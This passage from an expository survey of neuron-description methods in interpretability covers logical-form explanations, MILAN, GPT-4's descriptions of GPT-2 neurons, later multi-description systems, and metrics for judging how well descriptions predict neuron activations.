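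Most of the neurons expressed an abstraction for which the list has no word, as with the sports fields. For 50 neurons, the concepts in the formula were clearly related, such as things found in bathrooms. For another 28, the concepts seemed unrelated but the images shared a visual pattern. For example, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" fires on vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label.

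The remaining 10 had formulas that narrowed a concept by excluding part of it. One of them, (water OR river) AND NOT blue, has an exclusion like the one in the invented example.

For a polysemantic neuron, OR joins unrelated concepts. A reader can't tell from the formula alone whether the concepts are related. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks like a list of unrelated objects until someone sees the rails in the pictures. The IoU doesn't help either, because it depends only on which pixels the formula covers. The proportions of 69 and 31 per cent therefore depend on the judgement of the people who looked at the images.

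### Formulas for a network that reads sentences

Mu and Andreas applied the same search to the network that compares a premise with a hypothesis. The concepts were the 2,000 most common words and a set of parts of speech, each recorded separately for the premise and the hypothesis, and four levels of word overlap between the two. They added an operator, NEIGHBORS, that replaces a word with the five words closest to it in meaning. They counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

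Many neurons responded to simple patterns of words. One fired when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis, which tended to push the network's answer towards contradiction. Another fired when the two sentences shared most of their words, which pushed the answer towards entailment. These shortcuts often work on the training data without the reasoning the task calls for. Mu and Andreas used such neurons to construct misleading sentences, as described in the previous section.

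This network also shows why IoU scores are hard to compare between neurons. The formula for neuron 473 requires a noun in the premise and excludes hypotheses that contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". It scores 0.586, far above any average in the image network, yet Mu and Andreas list the neuron as "unclear". Almost every premise contains a noun, so the formula is true of most sentence pairs. A neuron that fires on more than half of the inputs will match such a formula well, whatever the neuron detects.

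A neuron with an accurate description doesn't necessarily help the network. In the scene classifier, the network was more accurate on images where neurons with high IoU fired (a correlation of 0.31), but in the sentence network the correlation was −0.60. If a few words are enough to predict when a neuron in the sentence network fires, the neuron has probably learned one of the shortcuts.

### Describing weaker activations

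The 0.5 per cent threshold excludes almost all of a neuron's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) therefore used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, and searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. The original search would have taken too long, so they first estimated which formulas could score well. On average, this reduced the number of formulas per neuron that needed an exact IoU calculation from 39,656 to 129, and the search time from about an hour to under two minutes.

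The table gives the average precision and recall for the scene classifier. Precision is the share of pixels fitting the formula that have a neuron activation in the given range, and recall is the share of pixels in that range that fit the formula.

| Activations described | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5 per cent, one label | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Top 0.5 per cent, formula | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
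| Highest of five ranges | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Fourth range | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Third range | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Second range | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Lowest range | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The formulas for the five ranges have an average IoU of 0.15, almost twice that of the original formulas. Most of this gain comes from the lowest two ranges and is misleading. Their formulas are often combinations of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found that untrained networks received the same kind of formula in every range, so it is what the search returns when there is nothing to describe. In the trained network, 93 per cent of the lowest ranges and 37 per cent of the second-lowest had these default formulas. In the highest range, IoU was only 0.01 higher than with the original method.

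The middle ranges did reveal behaviour that a single threshold misses. One neuron responded to streets, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the formulas for all five ranges were related. About 85 per cent were polysemantic by this criterion. They warn that this judgement is subjective. The requirement is also much stricter than the one behind the earlier figure of 31 per cent.

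Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much a neuron's weaker activations matter to the network. They ablated each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded how the accuracy and the loss (a measure of error) changed on each image. The 0.2 per cent of images with the highest activations accounted for 1.5 per cent of a neuron's total effect, the top 10 per cent for 31 per cent, and the top half for 77 per cent. Each strongly activating image therefore matters more than an average one, but they are so rare that a description based only on them leaves out most of the neuron's effect.

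Their alternative replaces logic with a weighted sum. A description is a short list of concepts c_i with weights w_i, and the activation it predicts for an image x is

s(x) = Σ_i w_i P(c_i | x),

where P(c_i | x) is the probability that the concept is present. These probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method first fits a weighted sum with few non-zero weights. It then builds the final description one concept at a time, testing the ten most promising candidates at each step, and stops when another concept adds too little or the list reaches ten.

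For one neuron in ResNet-50, the description included snow and skiing, which produce its highest activations, and dogs, which produce weaker ones. Methods that used only the images with the highest activations missed the dogs. On images the method had not used, the predicted and real activations had an average correlation of 0.38 across neurons in the second-to-last layer, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. The method's correlation was 0.29 when it used human labels instead of SigLIP. Oikarinen and Weng used a different version of SigLIP to make the test predictions for every method. The two versions may match concepts to images in similar ways, which would favour descriptions made with SigLIP, but the advantage remained in a repeat of the test with another family of models.

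These comparisons do not show whether weighted sums are better than logical formulas, because the main tests did not include any formulas. Oikarinen and Weng object that clustered descriptions need up to fifteen concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways, while a weighted sum is easier to read and faster to find. A weighted sum also predicts how strongly a neuron fires, not just whether it fires.

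However, a sum has its own weakness, because each concept contributes the same amount whatever else is in the image. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 on images that contain both grass and animals, and 0 on all others. If the four combinations of grass and animals are equally common, the best weights for "grass" and "animals" are one third each. The sum then predicts 0.67 for cows in a field and 0.33 for an empty lawn, where the neuron's activation is 0. The formula "grass AND animals", applied to whole images, would predict the activation exactly.

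### Is there a better formula that the search missed?

A beam search can discard a concept early that would have been useful later. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) examine how often this happens in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, one of two papers that first appeared in November 2025 and address different weaknesses of the original method. They calculate upper and lower limits on the IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. Their algorithm discards a partial formula when its upper limit is below a score that another is certain to achieve, so the formula that remains at the end must be the best. With Broden's labels, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search.

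With formulas of up to three concepts, the beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9 per cent of neurons in ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet-161. But for the ResNet neurons whose formulas differed, the optimal formulas raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077, and the gains in the other two networks were even smaller. Formulas of this length score poorly because the concepts do not match the neurons well, not because the search misses good combinations.

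The differences can still change what a description means. For one neuron, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas have the same IoU because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The first formula implies that the neuron would ignore such a ball pit, but there is no evidence for this.

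The guarantee applies only to a given dataset, list of concepts and maximum length. It also assumes that each concept appears once and that the formula grows by one concept at a time. This excludes "(white AND cat) OR (black AND dog)", which joins two combinations that must each be built first. Mu and Andreas's definition of a logical form allows this formula, but their search also adds one concept at a time, so it could not have found the formula in this form.

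### Concepts missing from the list

Even the best formula can use only concepts that someone has labelled. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces human labels with a segmentation model, which takes any word and marks the parts of an image that match it. The user supplies a list of words, the model draws a mask for each, and the search for formulas proceeds as before.

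On the scene classifier, where human labels also existed, the average IoU for the highest activations was 0.079 with the segmentation model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. Each score depends on its own set of masks, so the higher score does not show that the new descriptions are more accurate. The two methods shared only 56 per cent of their labels for these activations. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others came from mistakes by the segmentation model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines.

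The method is more useful where no suitable labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin examined 2,048 neurons in a network that identifies bird species. When they used an existing dataset of labelled scenes, the descriptions included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. The neuron may well fire on pool tables, but we can't learn from this how it responds to birds. The new method produced descriptions that suited the task when it was given photographs of birds and a list of species, colours and body parts.

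One hundred people rated the descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5. The new method's descriptions scored 4.30 for relevance to identifying birds, compared with 1.51 for those from the scene dataset and 2.59 for those from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary. But the fixed vocabulary scored highest for how well the concepts matched the images, with 3.83 against 3.32 for the new method. Its descriptions used general words such as "bird", which fit photographs of birds but don't help distinguish one species from another.

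A user can also extend the list after seeing the results. One neuron in the scene classifier had a description about trade and brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. Its images seemed to show shops and shop windows, which were not on the list. After La Rosa and Gilpin added them, the new description included them and scored higher. They argue that an unsuitable suggestion does no harm, because the search will reject it. It could still do some harm, because the segmentation model assigns each pixel to the most likely word in a group, so a new word can change the masks of the others.

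### What logical forms cannot express

AND, OR and NOT cannot express "near", as the first section noted, and adding more concepts to the list doesn't help. In these image methods, AND applies to one pixel at a time. Almost no pixel is both grass and cow, so "grass AND cow" covers almost nothing, while "grass OR cow" includes every empty lawn. "Grass AND pasture" might come closer to "grass near animals", because a scene label applies to every pixel in the image, but it would still miss grass near animals in a zoo or a garden.

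Formulas about sentences have a similar problem, because the concepts for the sentence network record which words appear but not their order. The same formulas are therefore true of "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog", so no formula could describe a neuron that responds to only one of them.

Some visual patterns are also hard to include, even with an open vocabulary. La Rosa and Gilpin found neurons whose descriptions named different objects depending on whether the masks were human or automatic, although the images shared a pattern that neither set of concepts contained. Current segmentation models are designed mainly to find objects and need further work before they can mark such patterns.

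Mu and Andreas left spatial relations such as "above" and "below" to future work. La Rosa and Gilpin credit later researchers with adding relative position and hierarchies of concepts. Each addition needs its own definition and makes the search larger. An operator for "near" still can't express that one object is inside another or that a person is holding an object.

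## How is a neuron described in ordinary language?

People can say that one thing is inside another, or that a person is holding an object, without a predefined operator or list of concepts. A program that writes ordinary language could do the same, but it first has to learn how people describe what neurons respond to. MILAN learned this from 60,000 examples.

### Collecting descriptions from people

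Existing caption datasets were unsuitable because each caption describes the scene in a single image, while a neuron description has to state what regions of many images have in common. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* therefore introduced a dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, based on about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. Four of the networks classify images, two generate them, and one is a vision transformer that learned from images without labels.

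Three people described each neuron. Each person saw the neuron's 15 exemplar images with the firing regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence summarising everything inside those regions. They were told that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. The workers were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had to pass a short test. They received 8 cents per description and spent about 30 seconds on each.

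People could describe the same neuron quite differently. Three people described the same images as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". A wooden pole fits the first two descriptions, but a long, thin loaf of bread fits only the second.

### How MILAN chooses a description

Hernandez and colleagues trained two models on these texts. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees the exemplar set E would write the description d. A language model, which takes no images as input, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about an arbitrary neuron.

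MILAN's captioning model attends to 15 images, whereas an ordinary one attends to different places in a single image. A pretrained image classifier supplies features of each image, from early layers that detect colours and edges to late ones that detect objects. MILAN uses the mask to keep mainly the features from the region where the neuron fired. The late features also depend on what surrounds that region, so they can give the captioning model information about a nearby cow even if the mask covers only grass. The captioning model then generates a description word by word.

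Choosing the description with the highest p(d | E) would favour phrases that suit almost any set of images. MILAN corrects for this by subtracting part of the description's general probability:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

Suppose the captioning model has three candidates for the grass neuron. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Candidate | p(d \| E) | p(d) | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.2 | Score with λ = 1 |
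|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an animal | 0.05 | 0.04 | −3.00 | −2.35 | 0.22 |
| grass near animals | 0.04 | 0.0005 | −3.22 | −1.70 | 4.38 |
| grass animals near | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | −8.52 | −5.75 | 5.30 |

With λ = 0, the score is the same as in plain captioning, and "an animal" ranks first. With λ = 0.2, "grass near animals" ranks first. It is 80 times rarer than "an animal" in general, so it can be up to 2.4 times less probable for these images and still rank higher.

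With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the images, the measure Hernandez and colleagues started with. They found that it produced clumsy text because it penalises common words such as "the". In the example, it selects the garbled phrase because the phrase's extreme rarity outweighs its poor fit. MILAN avoids most such text by taking only 50 candidates, all probable under the captioning model, and by giving p(d) a small weight.

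This weighting makes descriptions more specific, but it doesn't test them against the neuron. MILAN chooses "grass near animals" because people seldom write it about other neurons, and it doesn't measure the neuron's response to an empty lawn. Still, Hernandez and colleagues found that MILAN's descriptions were somewhat closer to human ones with the weighted score than with plain captioning.

### What MILAN gets wrong

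Hernandez and colleagues show several kinds of failure, each next to a person's description of the same neuron.

| Person's description | MILAN's description |
|---|---|
| yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects | Noodle dishes |
| sea life | Similar color patterns |
| the crowd | Athletes |

In the first case, MILAN mislabelled brass instruments as noodles. In the second, its training data contained no sea life, and it gave a vague phrase that would suit many neurons. In the third, the neuron responded to spectators, but MILAN described the players they were watching. The surroundings that help it recognise grass near animals may have caused this error.

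MILAN can also leave out part of what a neuron responds to. It left out the cupcakes when describing a neuron that fires on dog faces and cupcakes. It wrote "Food" where a person wrote "fruit, insects, food", and "Grass" where a person wrote "green animals and plants". These omissions matter because MILAN is meant to write compositional descriptions, and a simpler description with a part missing can still look complete.

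Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while people's averaged 4.5 words and used 4,600. One reason may be that a captioning model multiplies the probabilities of successive words, so a longer description usually has a lower p(d | E). The correction for p(d) typically offsets only a fifth of this loss.

Later description methods did not need training on a special dataset because general-purpose models had improved. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* presents Describe-and-Dissect, which combines existing models of images and text. It needs no annotated neurons or list of concepts, and users can replace its component models as better ones appear.

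### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older language model. The researchers had no dataset like MILANNOTATIONS to train on. Instead, they gave GPT-4 instructions, a few worked examples and a record of each neuron's activations.

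*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they selected the five excerpts that contained the highest activations. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list, with one token and its activation on each line, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the pattern.

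This format preserves the strength of each activation, but it breaks up the text and makes it about four times as long. Lee and colleagues tried four alternatives. One put square brackets around the tokens with high activations, and another left the text unchanged and listed those tokens after it. Five of the researchers rated the resulting descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

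When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the plain text with a list scored 4.31, the bracketed text 4.05 and the original format 3.49. Adding the activation values to the brackets and the list lowered the rating to 3.84, so the extra numbers seem to have made the task harder for the weaker model. When GPT-4 wrote them, all the formats scored between 4.27 and 4.40, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The plain text with a list still had the advantage of a prompt less than half as long.

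The original format is still used on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions, whose *oai_token-act-pair* page adapts it to newer models. EleutherAI, a research group, instead shows running text with double angle brackets around the words on which the neuron fires. One of its examples marks "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". These phrases share almost no words, but a person can see at once that they come from idioms.

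According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, most of GPT-4's descriptions predicted the neurons' activations poorly. The descriptions improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its text based on the neuron's responses to them. OpenAI also suggests that some neurons may have no good short description, because they respond to many different things or to a single concept that people have no word for. Even a better describer might need a paragraph to explain such a concept.

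### Choosing among many drafts

A describer can write very different descriptions from the same evidence. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one with the highest simulation score. This score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that another model predicts from the description alone. The table gives five candidates for one neuron, some shortened.

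| Candidate description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| specific terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| activation occurs on specific delimited terms | 0.04 |
| mentions of stability, reliability | 0.08 |
| tokens with specific capitalized letters, especially "A", "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" | 0.86 |

The exemplars include English, Russian and Italian text on unrelated subjects but share a sequence of letters. The candidate description about stability is based on a meaning wrongly read into the letters "stab". The one about "delimited terms" probably describes the prompt itself, in which Choi and colleagues had put double curly brackets around the tokens on which the neuron fired.

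Generating dozens of candidates for every neuron is expensive, so Choi and colleagues trained the describer to write better ones. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons. They then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring candidate for each neuron. The improved describer wrote 25 candidates for every neuron, and the best of these went into their database. The whole procedure cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the 458,752 neurons.

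Each neuron in this database has two descriptions, one for its strongly positive activations and one for its strongly negative ones, because neurons in Llama 3.1 can have both. The two descriptions are sometimes related. For example, one neuron had its highest activations on texts that mention the Eastern Sierra or the east and west coasts, and its lowest on texts about places in the American Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound.

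Feldhus and Kopf point out that a description also depends on the describer, and language models often write descriptions that are too broad. Neuronpedia has two descriptions of one sparse-autoencoder feature in a Llama model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described it as "databases and data collection", while OpenAI's o4-mini described it as flagging sentences that list what a resource contains, with verbs such as "includes". The sentence "The company collects data about its customers" fits only Gemini's description, while "The box contains three screws" might fit only o4-mini's.

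### Running experiments and writing several descriptions

All these describers start from inputs that someone else has chosen, but MAIA, a 2024 agent for vision models, can choose its own. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) summarises MAIA as a model that coordinates a set of interpretability tools, creates new inputs and selects representative examples over several rounds. To test the grass neuron, such an agent could generate images of an empty lawn and a cow on a road and check whether the neuron fires on either.

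More experiments do not help if the describer must write a single description for a neuron with several unrelated meanings. The description may be broad enough to cover them all, or it may describe only one accurately. PRISM, which Kopf and colleagues published in 2025, produces several descriptions per neuron. It is unrelated to the system of the same name in the first section, which reads instructions from activations. Feldhus and Kopf's survey reports that PRISM was tested on neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B and on sparse-autoencoder features, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini as the describers.

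NeuronScope also gives each neuron several descriptions. GPT-4o writes broad drafts from the exemplars and splits them into sentences that each state one condition. A clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar meanings, and the most central sentence in each group becomes a description. GPT-4o then refines each description over up to five rounds. In each round it receives the earlier versions and their simulation scores, writes eight new versions and keeps the best. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B received about five descriptions on average, and neurons in two other models received a little over two.

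The published example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, shows how this can go wrong. In one draft, the neuron fires on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", and the splitting step kept this as two sentences, but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. Two of the six concern the start of a comment in computer code, so together they give the neuron fewer than six distinct meanings. Another mentions empty double curly brackets in code. The prompt also used double curly brackets to mark firing words, so the describer may again have described its own instructions.

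Another neuron fires on the names of American university towns. Choi and colleagues' method described it as firing on specific US cities, often near the name of a university, and listed eight of them, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world in any context. These describe the same subject at three levels of generality. The last includes the other two, so joining all three with OR implies that the neuron fires on Paris and Tokyo.

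Rewriting raised NeuronScope's simulation scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 over the same system without that step. Liu and colleagues also set its descriptions beside those from Choi and colleagues' method, but gave no scores for that comparison. They examined only the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often. Their results therefore do not show that NeuronScope is the strongest describer of 2026. Ranking it against its rivals would require running them all on the same neurons with the same test.

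### Does the meaning of a description come from its parts?

The meaning of "grass near animals", like that of a logical form, comes from its parts and how they combine. Linguists call this compositionality. Someone who understands "grass near animals" and "birds under bridges" can also understand "grass under bridges" without having seen the phrase before. The reason to describe neurons in language is that a describer can combine words to name something that isn't on any list. Idioms are the standard exception to compositionality, since nobody can work out the meaning of "over the moon" from its words.

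Free text also often leaves unclear how the parts of a description combine. In "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", the colours may apply to everything listed or only to the animals, and each thing may have both colours or just one. In a logical form, brackets would settle the first question, and the choice between AND and OR would settle the second. In neuron descriptions, "and" often means OR. For example, the neuron described as "dog faces and cupcakes" fires on either.

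### The objection from vagueness

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) object in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that even a well-formed description may not specify when the neuron fires. Their examples come from GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. Another is "mentions of pizza and related food items", where "related" could cover Italian food in general, pizza ingredients or both. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain "related to".

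Their example "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" has the same fault. To see how this affects a test, suppose a collection of texts mentions a year 100 times, and the neuron fires on 60 of these mentions and nothing else. Of the 100 mentions, 55 are of years in the 1980s or from 2000 to 2009, and the neuron fires on 50 of those.

| Reading of the description | Mentions covered | Precision | Recall |
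|---|---|---|---|
| It fires on all years | 100 | 60 / 100 = 0.60 | 60 / 60 = 1.00 |
| It fires only on years in those two decades | 55 | 50 / 55 = 0.91 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 |

The text could also mean only that most of the neuron's firings are on years in those decades. This is true, since 50 of the 60 are, but it doesn't predict whether the neuron will fire on "1995". "2000s" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a decade or a century.

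People resolve ambiguity in a description by asking the speaker what was meant. Huang and colleagues point out that this isn't possible with current describers. In their own tests, they had to decide that "between 2000 and 2003" included both end years, and they excluded sentences for which a description was ambiguous. They suggest that a restricted form of English could remove some of the ambiguity, but readers would then need training to interpret it. They conclude that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be a better choice.

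A program would remove the ambiguity in the example about years. It might return "fires" for every number from 1980 to 1989 or from 2000 to 2009, and "does not fire" for everything else. A reader would know exactly what it predicts for "1995", and a computer could check it on millions of texts. Choi and colleagues also mention programs as a possible way to describe neurons. A program would suit their neuron for the letters "ab" well, and Huang and colleagues used programs to test descriptions about spelling.

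### What text can express and formulas cannot

A program for "grass near animals" would be much harder to write. It would need a grass detector, an animal detector and a maximum distance between the two. The distance could be precise, but the detectors would be other neural networks or sets of human labels, with their own unclear cases. Logical forms have the same weakness. Their operators are exact, but "blue" covers whatever the annotators labelled blue. La Rosa and Gilpin found that replacing human labels with automatic ones changed nearly half the concepts in the formulas.

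For many neurons, no suitable detector exists. MILAN described one neuron as responding to the top boundaries of horizontal objects. People described others as "two of the same object next to each other" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". These phrases are clear, and a reader can think of new images to test them on. A formula restricted to the concepts in Broden could only list objects with such a shape, as with the cradles, buses and fire escapes in the last section. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that natural language is expressive and that people can use it without learning a special notation.

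Many of GPT-4's vague neuron descriptions are easy to make precise in ordinary English. "Full stops, but not question marks" and "years from 1980 to 1989 and from 2000 to 2009, and rarely other years" are both exact enough to test, and neither requires training to read. The vagueness in such cases comes from how GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and a describer could be instructed to state what each description excludes. NeuronScope already calls for sentences that each state a single condition a test could disprove.

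The phrase "related to" is hard to remove from neuron descriptions because a neuron's activations may not match the boundaries of any ordinary concept. A neuron may fire on pizza, often on pasta and occasionally on other restaurant food. An exact formula would draw a boundary that the neuron doesn't have, while a vague phrase would leave a tester to guess which inputs it covers. A description could instead give the general idea in words and list a few borderline inputs, such as pizza, pasta and a burger, with the neuron's measured activation on each. This would be longer than most description methods allow, but a reader could understand it and a tester would know what to check.

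## How well does a description predict when the neuron fires?

One way to judge a neuron description is to compare it with a person's description of the same neuron. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* makes this comparison for MILAN and three alternatives. For each test, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of MILAN's training data, then used MILAN to describe that network's neurons. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares texts using the vectors a language model assigns to their words, so "sea" can partly match "ocean".

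| Network | Logical forms | Network Dissection | Plain captioning | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, objects | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN scored highest on every network, but the measure favours it because the reference texts are short English phrases written by people, and MILAN learned to write from such phrases. A formula such as (water OR river) AND NOT blue reads nothing like them, even if it predicts the neuron's firing exactly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the formulas also scored low because they drew on a smaller vocabulary than Network Dissection did in this test, and because their extra terms reduced the match with short human phrases.

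Scoring with BERTScore also assumes that a neuron has one correct description, although MILAN's annotators sometimes described the same neuron very differently. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, consider such comparisons unreliable for this reason. Many neurons fire for several unrelated concepts or for a visual pattern that has no name, so no single description is correct for them. The annotators also saw only 15 images per neuron, so a description could agree with theirs and still fail on other images.

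### Comparing activations with labels

A more direct test compares the description with the neuron's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that their tests share a structure. Each test records the neuron's activation on every input in a probing dataset as a vector a, and whether the description fits each input as a vector c, with 1 for a fit and 0 otherwise. The score is a function of a and c.

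The tests differ in the function they use, the source of the labels in c (a labelled dataset, human raters or another model), the unit they compare (whole inputs, pixels or tokens) and the probing dataset. The probing dataset should not overlap with the inputs that the describer used, because a description can fit those by chance.

Their example is a neuron that fires only on pets. The probing dataset has six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The description "dog" gives c = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Let TP (true positives) be the number of images that fit the description and make the neuron fire, FP (false positives) the number that fit but leave it silent, and FN (false negatives) the number that make it fire but don't fit. Then

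precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. IoU, which equals TP / (TP + FP + FN), always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

These measures need a threshold for firing. Correlation does not, because it uses the activations themselves:

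ρ = (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c),

where n is the number of inputs, μ is a vector's mean and σ its standard deviation. It is 1 when the labels and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
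| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined |

Precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet", although both are too specific. Recall gives "animal" a perfect score, although it is too general. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the description fits every image and so makes the same prediction for all of them.

The terms "precision" and "recall" can be confusing in older papers because some researchers treat the neuron as a detector and the concept as the correct answer, which swaps the two measures.

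### Two checks on the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks for metrics. Both start with labels that match a neuron well. The missing-labels check deletes a random half of the 1s in c, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels check adds 1s at random until their number doubles, which imitates a description that is too general. Either change makes the labels worse, so the score should fall.

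Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of a million inputs and the original labels for a rare concept match it exactly, so every metric in the table starts at 1. The middle columns give the score after each change, and the last two show how often the score fell when Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on real vision and language models.

| Metric | Score with half the labels missing | Score with twice as many labels | Real units whose score fell, missing labels | Real units whose score fell, extra labels |
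|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the labels match the neuron's firing. It barely changes in the example because, on almost every input, the concept is absent and the neuron does not fire. This imbalance caused most of the failures in the study. It matters especially for sparse autoencoders, whose training encourages each feature to fire rarely.

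A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units, both in the real models and in simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for a fit varies.

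Recall doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad, and this affects many published results. When researchers show people a neuron's top-activating examples and ask whether a description fits, they measure recall. The raters never see inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, so with the pets neuron they would have to accept "animal" as readily as "pet". Bau and colleagues tested Network Dissection's labels this way. The method remains popular partly because nobody has to label the inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire.

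Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons with a known meaning, such as the output neurons of a classifier, because a metric can pass both checks and still be poor. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Recall scored only 0.67. They are wary of cosine similarity despite its high result, because adding the same constant to every activation can change the similarity. They also caution that hidden neurons may behave differently from output neurons.

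### The simulation score

The simulation score from the last section is also a correlation. Bills and colleagues devised it to test GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They had GPT-4 use each description to predict the neuron's activations on excerpts of text. GPT-4 may also use cues in the excerpts that are unrelated to the description, a problem the next section covers.

Correlation passes both checks when the inputs are a random sample, but Bills and colleagues did not use one. Simulating a neuron takes a lot of compute, and a small random sample would contain few or no activations of a neuron that rarely fires. They therefore scored each description on ten excerpts, five that contained the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random.

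Huang and colleagues show how this can hide a serious error. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, the precision is 0.5. The error affects the score only if one of the excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

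If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, this chance is about 0.5 per cent, so the description has a 99.5 per cent chance of a perfect score. But its correlation over a million excerpts would be about 0.71, as in the table above. A sample would need almost 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of including "2001".

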